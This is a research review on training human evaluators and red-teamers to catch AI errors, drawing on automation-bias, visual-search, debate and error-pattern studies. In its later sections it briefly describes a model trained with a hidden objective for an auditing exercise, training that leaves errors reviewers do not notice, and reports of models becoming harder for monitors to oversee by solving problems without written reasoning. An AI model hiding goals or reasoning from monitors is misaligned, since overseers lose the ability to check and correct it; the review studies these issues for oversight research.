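Flawed explanations are probably not needed for teaching people to judge the task itself. If Trattner is right, making people check sound explanations teaches them at least as much as showing them flawed ones, without exposing them to false reasons. If he is wrong and people learn something extra from errors, trainees who see only sound explanations miss that benefit, though it may be small, judging by the research on erroneous examples. Including flawed explanations creates the risk that some trainees will miss the flaw, or keep using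 the false reason after the correction. No experiment has directly compared the two approaches, so this is a judgment about risk.

A trainer can make trainees check a correct explanation by asking a question it doesn't answer. After trainees read a correct account of why the mute lowers the violin's resonance frequency, the trainer could ask which change would raise it: fitting a lighter bridge of the same stiffness, bowing harder, or standing closer to the instrument. Anyone who has understood that mass matters will choose the lighter bridge. Someone who confuses frequency with amplitude may choose bowing harder, and the trainer will learn of the confusion without having caused it.

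Flawed explanations are harder to leave out of training when the skill being taught is finding errors or knowing where a particular AI tends to fail. Trainees who see only sound explanations never practise rejecting a flawed one, and may stop looking for flaws once they realise there aren't any. A trainer could start with flaws that trainees know enough to find, give hints for harder ones, and explain every flaw before the session ends.

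## Does practising on an AI's failures make people better at catching them?

Practice helps people catch an AI's failures, but mainly failures like the ones they practised on. People who have seen an automated system give a wrong diagnosis check its later diagnoses more carefully, and in one experiment fewer of them accepted the next wrong one. People who have only seen such a system overlook faults don't seem to get this benefit. Most of the evidence comes from students running a simulated space capsule or looking for letters on a screen, so applying it to AI oversight is an inference.

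This kind of practice aims to improve a person's model of the AI rather than their task model.

### Seeing a failure or only hearing about it

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings. All of them were warned that the aid might fail, but only some met wrong diagnoses during training. Those who did later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only warned, though their checking was still incomplete.

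This experiment provides weaker evidence on whether participants caught more errors, because only five people (about 21%) accepted a wrong diagnosis in the final test.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested this directly in a larger experiment with the same simulation. In it, 88 engineering students used an aid that made a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. For half of them, the aid had also made one at the start, followed by either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure.

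| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

In total, nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The researchers report this difference as significant (p < .03), but an exact test, which is better for such small counts, gives a p-value of about .05. Most of the advantage came after five correct diagnoses and little of it after 20. The benefit may have been wearing off, or this pattern may be chance, since it would change if two or three students had responded differently.

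Students' checking suggests that the effect of the early failure wasn't wearing off. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, the failure sharply reduced trust in the aid, and trust then slowly recovered. But they still opened 97% of the readings they needed over the whole two hours, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. Nobody tested the students again on a later day.

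The students also found out about the aid's failures within minutes, because the warning light stayed red if they ordered the wrong repair. Evaluators often get no such feedback, so they would need a trainer to reveal the failures.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes more pessimistically that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, because some people who had already seen one wrong diagnosis still accepted a later one.

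### Looking without noticing

Checking more readings does not guarantee that people will catch more of an AI's errors. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings they needed, but five had opened them all. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of these five answered incorrectly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much too low.

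The same thing happened in an earlier experiment in the same paper by Manzey and colleagues. Of the 18 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

An organisation that records which sources its evaluators open could therefore be measuring only a habit of opening links. If an AI cites a drug trial, asking the evaluator what dose the patients received would be a better check than recording that they clicked the link.

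### Practice with one kind of failure

An automated aid can fail by giving a wrong diagnosis or by missing a fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether practice with missed faults would help people catch both kinds of failure. They told 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for some students and caught all ten for the others.

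In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then overlooked one. Of the students who had practised with silent failures, 18% missed this fault, compared with 80% of the others. When the aid overlooked another fault soon afterwards, the two groups missed it at similar rates (18% and 22%). One failure during the test had apparently taught the second group what the first had learned in training, though in a real capsule missing that fault could have had serious consequences.

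When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, the training made no difference. About three-quarters of the students accepted it, in roughly equal numbers from both groups. Students who had practised with silent failures looked at the system more often when no alarm was showing, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students. Up to then, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings, while those who accepted it had checked 49%.

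Sauer and colleagues later found a similar limit after a longer gap between training and testing. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours, each with an aid that was fully reliable, sometimes overlooked faults, or sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, all of them were tested on both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that overlooked faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. The groups started the test with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test.

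People who practise with an aid that fails only by reporting nothing may learn to trust it when it does report something. Similarly, a trainee who has only seen an AI code reviewer overlook bugs may read the code more carefully, yet still believe the AI when it attributes a bug to the wrong line. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover the possible failures of every function the system performs. This is feasible for an aid with two functions, but nobody can list every way a general-purpose language model might fail.

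### Rare errors are easier to miss

An overseer also has to stay alert when failures are rare. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched simulated baggage. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

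If evaluators behaved the same way, someone reviewing 1,000 answers with ten errors would miss three of them. The same person might have caught nine out of ten errors in a training course where half the answers were wrong.

People seem to miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before saying a target is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Experience doesn't remove the problem, since researchers have found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

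Telling people whether they were right can make them worse at catching rare failures. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review experiments in which people searched for rare targets with and without such feedback. In a test with driving scenes, people were more likely to miss hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they got feedback. The same happened when novices and experts looked for blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. This is probably because feedback on rare targets mostly confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing.

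Without feedback, people sometimes drift the other way. When a category becomes rare, they may start to include cases they would previously have left out. An evaluator who rarely sees a toxic reply might start marking merely blunt ones as toxic.

This complicates the case for outcome feedback, which otherwise seems to help people learn from explanations. If trainees get feedback on a realistic stream of outputs, nearly all of them correct, they could learn to approve everything. Trainers can avoid this by including more errors in practice than trainees will see at work. The resulting suspicion might be useful for a while, though nobody has measured how long it would last in an evaluator.

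### Adding targets for people to find

Real threats are rare in airport screening, so airports also show screeners artificial ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was artificial. Airports use the system mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, and screeners who do badly have to take more training. Errors planted among an AI's outputs would work in much the same way.

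Becker and colleagues tested whether artificial targets also help people find real ones. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. One picture in ten contained a T, and the students got no feedback on their answers. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 pictures with feedback, either in a block or spread among the others. Both arrangements helped students find more of the original Ts, and false alarms stayed at around 1% or 2%.

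In the next experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the added pictures contained a T, students found more of the original Ts but no more of the original Os. When ten of the 50 added pictures contained an O, students found slightly more Os. The benefit depended on how often students had seen that particular target. Similarly, practice with silent failures had not helped with wrong diagnoses.

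Eye tracking of another 32 students suggests why. They found 76% of the original targets when extra ones were added, compared with 68% otherwise. With the added targets, they looked earlier at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often. They didn't search more thoroughly, since they looked at about 17 of the 24 letters before giving up in either case. A last experiment indicated that the added pictures helped by making targets seem more common, not only by providing feedback.

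The number of artificial targets needed could be a problem for AI oversight. When Becker and colleagues added 50 pictures containing a T to a set of 250, the share with a T rose from 10% to 25%. Reaching 25% in a set of 1,000 AI outputs with ten real errors would mean adding 320 outputs with planted errors. Fewer might be enough, but adding ten Os helped only a little.

False alarms could also rise. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and these bursts also led them to report more targets that weren't there. That experiment used guns and knives in baggage, which are harder to recognise than the letter T. Errors in an AI's reasoning are even harder to recognise, so evaluators given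 many planted errors may well wrongly reject more answers.

Reading artificial targets also takes time that people could spend on other work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) compared with having two people screen each image. Instead of having evaluators read hundreds of planted errors, an organisation could have them read each other's cases, although evaluators who trained on the same AI may overlook the same things it does.

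### Teaching people where an AI fails

A trainer can also describe an AI's weak points directly, for example by saying "this model often gets unit conversions wrong". To decide which weaknesses are worth teaching, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall within a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones:

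*coverage = wrong answers in the pattern / all wrong answers*

*error ratio = wrong answers in the pattern / right answers in the pattern*

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 physics questions and gets 100 wrong. A trainer considers three patterns:

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a unit conversion | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Takes more than three steps | 80 | 520 | 80% | 0.15 |
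| Involves a muted violin | 2 | 1 | 2% | 2.0 |

The most useful thing for an evaluator to learn is that the AI is unreliable on unit conversions. An evaluator who works through those 60 questions from scratch will encounter 30 errors. The longer questions contain most of the errors, but finding them means working through 600 questions, and the AI is only slightly less reliable on these than it is overall. The AI usually gets the violin questions wrong, but they are too rare to be worth remembering.

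Stringham and colleagues count a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the AI is wrong at least one time in three. They suggest that patterns with a lower ratio could be worth teaching in medicine, where a single mistake can do serious harm.

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues built a system that looks for such patterns automatically, describes them in words and teaches them to people. According to Stringham and colleagues, the lessons improved people's accuracy when an image-recognition model helped them classify pictures. The lessons did not improve accuracy when GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, helped people answer questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

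Stringham and colleagues looked for the reason and ruled out a lack of patterns. On the health questions in MMLU, for instance, two subjects met the threshold and together contained 37% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors.

Finding the patterns automatically was harder. The researchers had another AI rate how well each method's descriptions matched subjects and skills on which a model was known to do badly, from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match). Mozannar's method averaged at most 3.25 for any model and set of questions. Showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, with averages of about 2.9 to 4.5. A description that scores 3 can still give an evaluator very little idea of where to look. One such description, for errors in abstract algebra, referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning".

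### Did the lessons help people predict errors?

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the 2023 experiment had measured the wrong thing. Someone who has learned where the AI fails may correctly distrust it on an anatomy question but be unable to answer the question alone, so their score with the AI's help won't improve.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and asked only whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, with "uncertain" as another possible answer. Participants then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, practised with feedback and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people improved, and the average gain was large relative to the variation between people (0.88 standard deviations, p = .0009).

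Much of this gain may come from the test's design. Five of the 20 questions appear to have matched none of the lessons, so the correct response was "uncertain". Nobody got these right before the lessons, when they couldn't have known which questions the lessons would leave out. Afterwards, 63% of responses to them were right. The improvement on these five questions alone would add about 16 points to the average score, while the reported gains were 20 points for people without graduate-level computer science and 11 points for those with it. The study also had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without any lessons.

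On the remaining questions, results varied by subject. People became better at predicting the AI's errors in nine subjects, including elementary mathematics, where their accuracy rose from 60% to 92%. They became worse in four, including moral scenarios, where their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. People were taught in one lesson that the AI did well on sociology, and they seem to have applied this to moral questions, where the AI often failed. They predicted failure on 16 of these questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards.

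Teaching overseers about an AI's strengths can therefore make them less careful in cases where they still need to be careful. These people applied what they had learned too widely, like the students who extended the tissue AI's error to new samples. Trainers could reduce this risk by showing cases just outside each pattern as well as inside it, such as a moral question next to a sociology one.

Predicting errors is closer to an evaluator's work than answering questions with an AI's help is, and researchers used the same kind of test with heatmaps. But evaluators also have to tell whether a particular answer is wrong, which this experiment didn't test.

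### Lessons about one model may not fit the next

Unlike knowledge of physics, knowledge of a model's mistakes may go out of date when a company releases a new model. Stringham and colleagues compared several models on the same set of school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5-turbo had five failure patterns that met their threshold for teaching, and the newer GPT-4o had one. If an evaluator had learned all five and then moved to GPT-4o, at least four would no longer have met that threshold.

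The one remaining pattern contained only 11% of GPT-4o's errors, while the five for GPT-3.5-turbo contained 38%. More accurate models may leave trainers with less to teach, because their remaining errors are scattered across many kinds of question. The threshold partly explains this, since a model that is rarely wrong will seldom be wrong a third of the time on any one kind of question. A trainer could lower the threshold, but trainees would then spend more time checking correct answers.

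An outdated lesson about an AI's weakness mostly wastes time. If the next physics model gets only three of the 60 unit conversions wrong, an evaluator who still checks them all will find three errors instead of 30. The new model may also make new errors in places the evaluator wasn't told to check. An outdated lesson about a strength is more dangerous because it encourages people to skip checks they now need.

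These comparisons show that patterns differ between models, but they don't measure how quickly a person's training becomes less useful. To measure that, researchers could train one group on a model's failures, train a second group on its successor's, and give a third group no lessons, then have all three look for errors in the successor. If the people with outdated lessons did worse than those with none, trainers would need to withdraw old lessons as well as write new ones.

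## What is known about how evaluators and red-teamers gain skill?

Very little is known about how evaluators gain skill, because most studies of AI oversight measure people's skill without trying to improve it. Even less is known about how red-teamers improve. No published study seems to have trained overseers on flawed explanations and later tested whether they could catch a new model's errors. Existing studies show that people miss many of an AI's errors even when they know the subject and know that the AI can be wrong.

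### The few studies that train people

Baer and colleagues gave people feedback on practice predictions and then tested them without it, which is fairly close to the missing design. Stringham and colleagues taught people an AI's failure patterns. But in both studies people predicted how an AI would behave instead of looking for a mistake in a particular answer, and the AI was the same in practice and in the test.

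*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) trained people to tell AI-written texts from human-written ones. Participants who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who got none and 50% expected from guessing. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they kept to a mistaken strategy that feedback would have exposed early.

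An evaluator who treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy may likewise do worse than chance on some kinds of answer and never find out in live use. But these are overall scores, so they don't show whether the skill lasted, and a person can recognise AI writing without being able to tell whether it is true.

### Experienced graders who went back to grading

People who know a subject well don't automatically know how to oversee an AI that works in it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people who had graded student work in computer science or psychology. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 41 student answers to each of two exercises, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

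Most participants started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this frustrating and realized they could not check everything that way. One participant had understood that the job was to oversee the AI, but "reverted to old habits" after seeing the exam answers.

After discussion, the groups preferred to check only some of the answers. They suggested checking unusual answers, those with zero or full marks, and those where a harsh mark might make a student fail. They expected the AI to do worse on the extreme cases, though they had no information about where it went wrong. One participant said that knowing more about the system would have made it easier to move from grading to overseeing.

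These graders understood the task well but had almost no understanding of the AI, so they resorted to solving everything from scratch, which was slow. Faas and colleagues studied what the graders did and how they felt about it, but didn't measure how many wrong marks they found. Checking a well-chosen sample might catch more errors than rushing through all 82 answers, but we can't tell from the workshops.

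They suggest that finding errors can be unpleasant. One participant looked for answers that the AI had scored too high, then felt bad about taking points away from students. Training that covers only how to find errors would not address this problem.

### Experts who missed more than half of the planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) counted the errors that people caught. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, and said how much they agreed with each one. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, which gave them 26 usable planted errors.

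The instructions warned raters that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, not copy them. Nobody told them that some errors were planted. Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if the rater marked their agreement as 1 or 2 out of 5. By this measure, raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's sound scores.

Raters caught bigger errors more often, noticing 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. On a five-point scale, a four-point error means giving the lowest score to something that deserves the highest, or the reverse. Raters missed almost half of these, even though they had already watched and scored the videos themselves.

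Dong and colleagues are more positive about the result. They emphasise that when a planted error and a sound score are paired at random, raters agreed less with the planted error about 77% of the time, which shows that raters could often tell good scores from bad ones. But an evaluator usually has to accept or reject one output at a time, and the rates of catches and false alarms are more informative for that task.

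Those rates would also give much worse results if errors were rare. In the comparison above, about a quarter of the AI's scores were wrong. If only ten of 1,000 outputs were wrong, an evaluator with the same rates would catch four or five of the errors and object to 99 sound outputs. The low-prevalence effect could mean the evaluator catches even fewer.

After seeing the AI's scores, raters revised only 21% of their own where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often notice a problem without acting on it. But someone who thinks the AI's score is wrong has a good reason to keep their own. To test whether people act on the problems they notice, it would be better to ask them to block or correct the AI's output.

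Raters with teaching experience could still miss errors in subjects they didn't know well. A biology video wrongly placed DNA copying in the first phase of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge.

The study measured raters' skill but was not designed to improve it. After raters saw the AI's unaltered scores, their average error against the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But they were scoring the same videos for a second time, and no group rescored them without the AI, so the improvement might be due to practice.

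### Preparing people before they question the AI

In *Confirmation bias*, the researchers tried to improve people's judgment by showing them both sides of a question before they worked with the AI. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People answered alone, questioned a GPT-3.5 model as much as they liked, and then answered again. The model's own answers, collected beforehand, were right for three of each person's four questions.

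Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which was meant to stop them from looking only for evidence that the AI was right. They got 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. Copying the model's original answers would have got 75% correct.

People who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. Evaluators most need help with these questions, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

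All participants in the study also took a tutorial, typically 18 minutes long, on some ways to question an AI. For example, they could ask for a specific fact before asking for the answer, or turn each possible answer into a separate true-or-false question and check whether the model contradicted itself. This was training in an evaluator's skill, but since everyone received it, the study can't show whether it helped.

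In the conversations, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, so people only had to believe it. In 40, they got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining what they had learned, or did both. The paper warns that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that was wrong in a consistent way or was good at deceiving people.

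The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 of GPT-4's written answers, 75% of which were right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. For a Lojban translation, the list might include looking up the exact meaning of the word for "cry". People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it.

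Doing research made both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They may have counted every true detail they found as support for the conclusion. For example, an evaluator who confirms that a mute adds mass to the bridge might easily become more confident in the violin argument, even though its reasoning goes wrong two lines later.

Judging 48 answers at 20 minutes each takes 16 hours, far longer than most of the training experiments described so far. Each person saw the questions in a different random order, so comparing early answers with late ones could have shown whether people improved with practice. The paper's main comparisons are between groups, so they don't measure this improvement.

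### Can people learn what the best evaluators do?

Some people were far better than others. Ten additional participants researched the same questions without seeing any AI output. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. Another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to tell whether working without AI is better, but the top scores show that a non-expert with a search engine could do well on these questions.

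The researchers tried to teach an AI what the top two had done by training GPT-4o on 72 records of the pair's research. The trained model produced its own research notes, but using them gave no better answers than asking GPT-4o directly. People might learn more from such records than the model did, for instance by watching a recording of a good evaluator deciding which claim to look up next, but the study didn't test this.

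Good results don't always come from skill at evaluating. The same paper re-analysed a 2022 experiment in which people with an AI had outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest.

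That strategy works as long as people have knowledge that the AI lacks. Suppose a person and an AI can each answer 70% of the questions, but not the same 70%. Together they can do very well even if the person never finds a flaw in an argument. Once the AI's knowledge covers everything the person knows and more, the person can contribute only by spotting bad reasoning. A test of evaluators therefore needs questions that they can't answer from memory.

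### Does judging debates make people better judges?

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people argued and judged questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time when two human advisers argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when a single human adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

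This was good practice by the standards of the earlier sections. Judges questioned the advisers, committed to a probability, and then saw the correct answer, which the researchers revealed so that judges could learn from their mistakes. They also got a score:

*score = log₂(p) − 0.05t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. After two extra rounds, a judge who is 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.25, while one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.42. A judge who is only 60% sure scores −0.84 if right and −1.42 if wrong. The score therefore rewards judges for being sure only when they have good reason to be.

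Even with this feedback, judges were overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time. In sessions with a single human adviser, their average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have got by saying "50%" at the start and stopping.

Sessions ran from February to August 2023, long enough for judges to improve, but the main results combine the whole period. Comparing early and late sessions would also be complicated, because the researchers added the single advisers in June and AI debaters in July. Judges differed in skill. The best two got all 36 of their human debates right, and everyone in the top half got at least 90%. These scores don't show whether the better judges had learned more or started out better.

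Training might address some of the judges' mistakes. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, judges had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% they had stopped after a single round. Michael and colleagues think that training judges would help. Requiring at least two rounds would prevent the early stopping with less effort than training. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which training judges would not fix.

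A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported a survey of 16 people who had judged debates. Three-quarters found debates easier to judge than a single adviser, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotations from the text. A trainer could teach judges to look for quotations, but the survey doesn't show whether doing so made these judges more accurate.

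*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent experiments with AI debaters and a total of 507 human judges. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser did not help. Each person judged only one debate so that earlier debates wouldn't influence later judgments, but researchers studying training would want to measure that influence.

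Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). Even a clear gain would have shown that people had learned about the topic, not that they had become better at judging arguments.

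*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI critics sometimes invented problems. An invented problem is another kind of flawed explanation, and it could teach evaluators to reject good work. These experiments concern what people can do with a critic's help, so they don't show whether people later find more flaws without it.

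Skill at judging debates may not be much use at work yet. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or related methods in production.

### How a red-teamer's skill differs

Evaluators mainly need to tell good outputs from bad ones, while red-teamers also need to think of failures that nobody has seen.

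*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the decisions AI agents make when red-teaming: which behaviours to look for, how to construct a situation that might bring them out, how to interpret what the system did and how to present the results. Human red-teamers presumably face the same decisions. Only the interpretation closely resembles an evaluator's task, so a course in spotting flawed explanations would probably leave much of a red-teamer's work unpractised.

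Red-teaming skill is also harder to score than evaluation skill. A trainer who knows which of 100 answers are wrong can count the errors an evaluator catches and the false alarms. But nobody knows how many failures a new system has, so a red-teamer who finds three might have found nearly all of them or hardly any.

In an auditing exercise, researchers give a model a known defect and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes one such exercise, in which three of four teams found the goal that the researchers had trained into a model. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. The result is therefore better evidence about access than about skill, and because the teams investigated only one model, it can't show whether practice improves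 people's auditing.

It is unclear how much red-teamers gain from experience, courses or feedback. The work itself might teach them only so much, because they usually find out at once when they make a system fail but hear nothing about the failures they missed. They could become very good at repeating one successful approach without getting better at finding other kinds of failure. Similarly, in the space-capsule experiments, practising with silent failures didn't help students catch wrong diagnoses.

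A wrong explanation may also affect evaluators and red-teamers differently, though this is an inference that no experiment seems to have tested. An evaluator might accept the violin argument and approve bad reasoning. A red-teamer could use the same argument to write a test problem. If the AI confuses amplitude with frequency, it should fail on a problem where one goes up and the other goes down.

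Being fooled also usually does less harm when it happens to a red-teamer. An evaluator who believes a false explanation may let a wrong answer through, while a red-teamer who follows a false lead may lose only an afternoon. But a false lead could do more harm if the red-teamer finds nothing and reports that the system is safe. For instance, a red-teamer who believed Claude's description of adding numbers by carrying the one might have tested only sums with a lot of carrying.

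The two jobs overlap. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, the evaluators who got the model to contradict itself had to invent questions that might expose an error, as red-teamers do. Practice at forming such questions could therefore help both groups.

### Practice errors may not resemble real ones

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's errors may be harder to catch than a person's. One, which is relevant to whether practice errors resemble real ones, is that AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an AI might write a test for scheming in another model and name the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to that model. A reviewer who is used to human mistakes may not think to check the file name.

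The other reason is that developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%, so they catch 74 of the 100. If training then removes three-quarters of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, 20 of each remain. The AI now makes fewer errors, but equally skilled reviewers catch only 20 of the 40, or 50% instead of 74%.

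Both points suggest that scores on a training course could be misleading, though neither is about such courses. Trainers can plant only errors they know about. Dong and colleagues, for example, left out planted errors if the experts had no clear consensus or if spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This made their measurements fairer but removed the kinds of error that are hardest to oversee.

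In the 2023 debate experiments, when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges still got the question right 87% of the time if the adviser was GPT-4, but only 60% of the time if it was a person. GPT-4 was bad at defending false claims, so a judge who had practised only on it could have become far too confident in their ability to spot a misleading argument. Newer models may be more persuasive.

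This pessimism rests on an argument rather than an experiment with reviewers, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. They are mainly concerned with alignment research, where experts may disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Evaluators who check arithmetic or code can more easily establish what is correct. Once someone has seen the file-name error, they can also look for it next time. This is a reason to practise on errors that AI systems have really made, although such practice can't familiarise evaluators with errors that nobody has found yet.

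The explanations may also become less useful to practise on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release and tracks how easily monitors can catch an AI doing something undesirable. Its researchers report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that let monitors do this are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

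Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the monitor is typically another AI, so applying these findings to human evaluators is an inference. A person can still ask a model to write out a full solution to a physics problem and check every line to test whether the argument is sound, so the skill of finding a false step remains useful. But if the model could have reached its answer without the written steps, they reveal less about how it works, and so help an overseer less in predicting where it will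 fail next.

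## How could a training programme be built and tested?

Over several weeks, evaluators could practise on a mix of sound and flawed AI explanations, get an independent correction after each one, and then take a test on telling the two apart. Experiments in other settings support some parts of this programme, and the rest are guesses.

### A programme for evaluators

Suppose a company is training people to check a language model's physics answers. The trainees attend four sessions, three weeks apart, and judge 40 answers in each session. Each answer includes its working. At five minutes an answer, a session takes a little over three hours.

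The trainer mixes sound explanations with several kinds of flawed ones, because people who practised on mixed problems or paintings learned more than those who practised on one kind at a time. The flaws should be ones that AI models have made, since invented errors may be easier to spot, though this is a guess. Some explanations should look flawed but be sound. *Verification Learning Theory* proposes test claims of this kind, such as a claim about adults who don't exercise regularly, backed by a trial in office workers who rarely exercise. The trial fits the claim, so a trainee who rejects it is applying the rule about mismatched evidence too widely.

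In the first three sessions, 12 of the 40 answers have a flaw. Research on phishing emails suggests that the share of flawed answers affects people's suspicion more than their skill. *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?* (Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez, 2024) analysed 593 people who practised on 40 emails, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. The share of phishing emails made no significant difference to how much people improved at telling phishing from genuine emails. But the more phishing emails people had practised on, the more willing they became to call an email phishing, and those in the 50% and 75% groups also became more overconfident. Deducting points for mistakes made no clear difference.

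A 30% share of flawed answers should therefore give trainees enough flaws to study without making them too suspicious. The last session has only four flawed answers, to prepare trainees for work where errors are rarer. Both numbers are guesses.

For each answer, the trainee takes four steps:

1. Solve the problem, or at least commit to an answer, before seeing the AI's.
2. Read the AI's explanation, mark it as sound or unsound, and say how sure they are.
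3. Write down what evidence would show that the AI's reason is wrong.
4. Read an independent correction that gives the right answer, the first false step and a sound reason.

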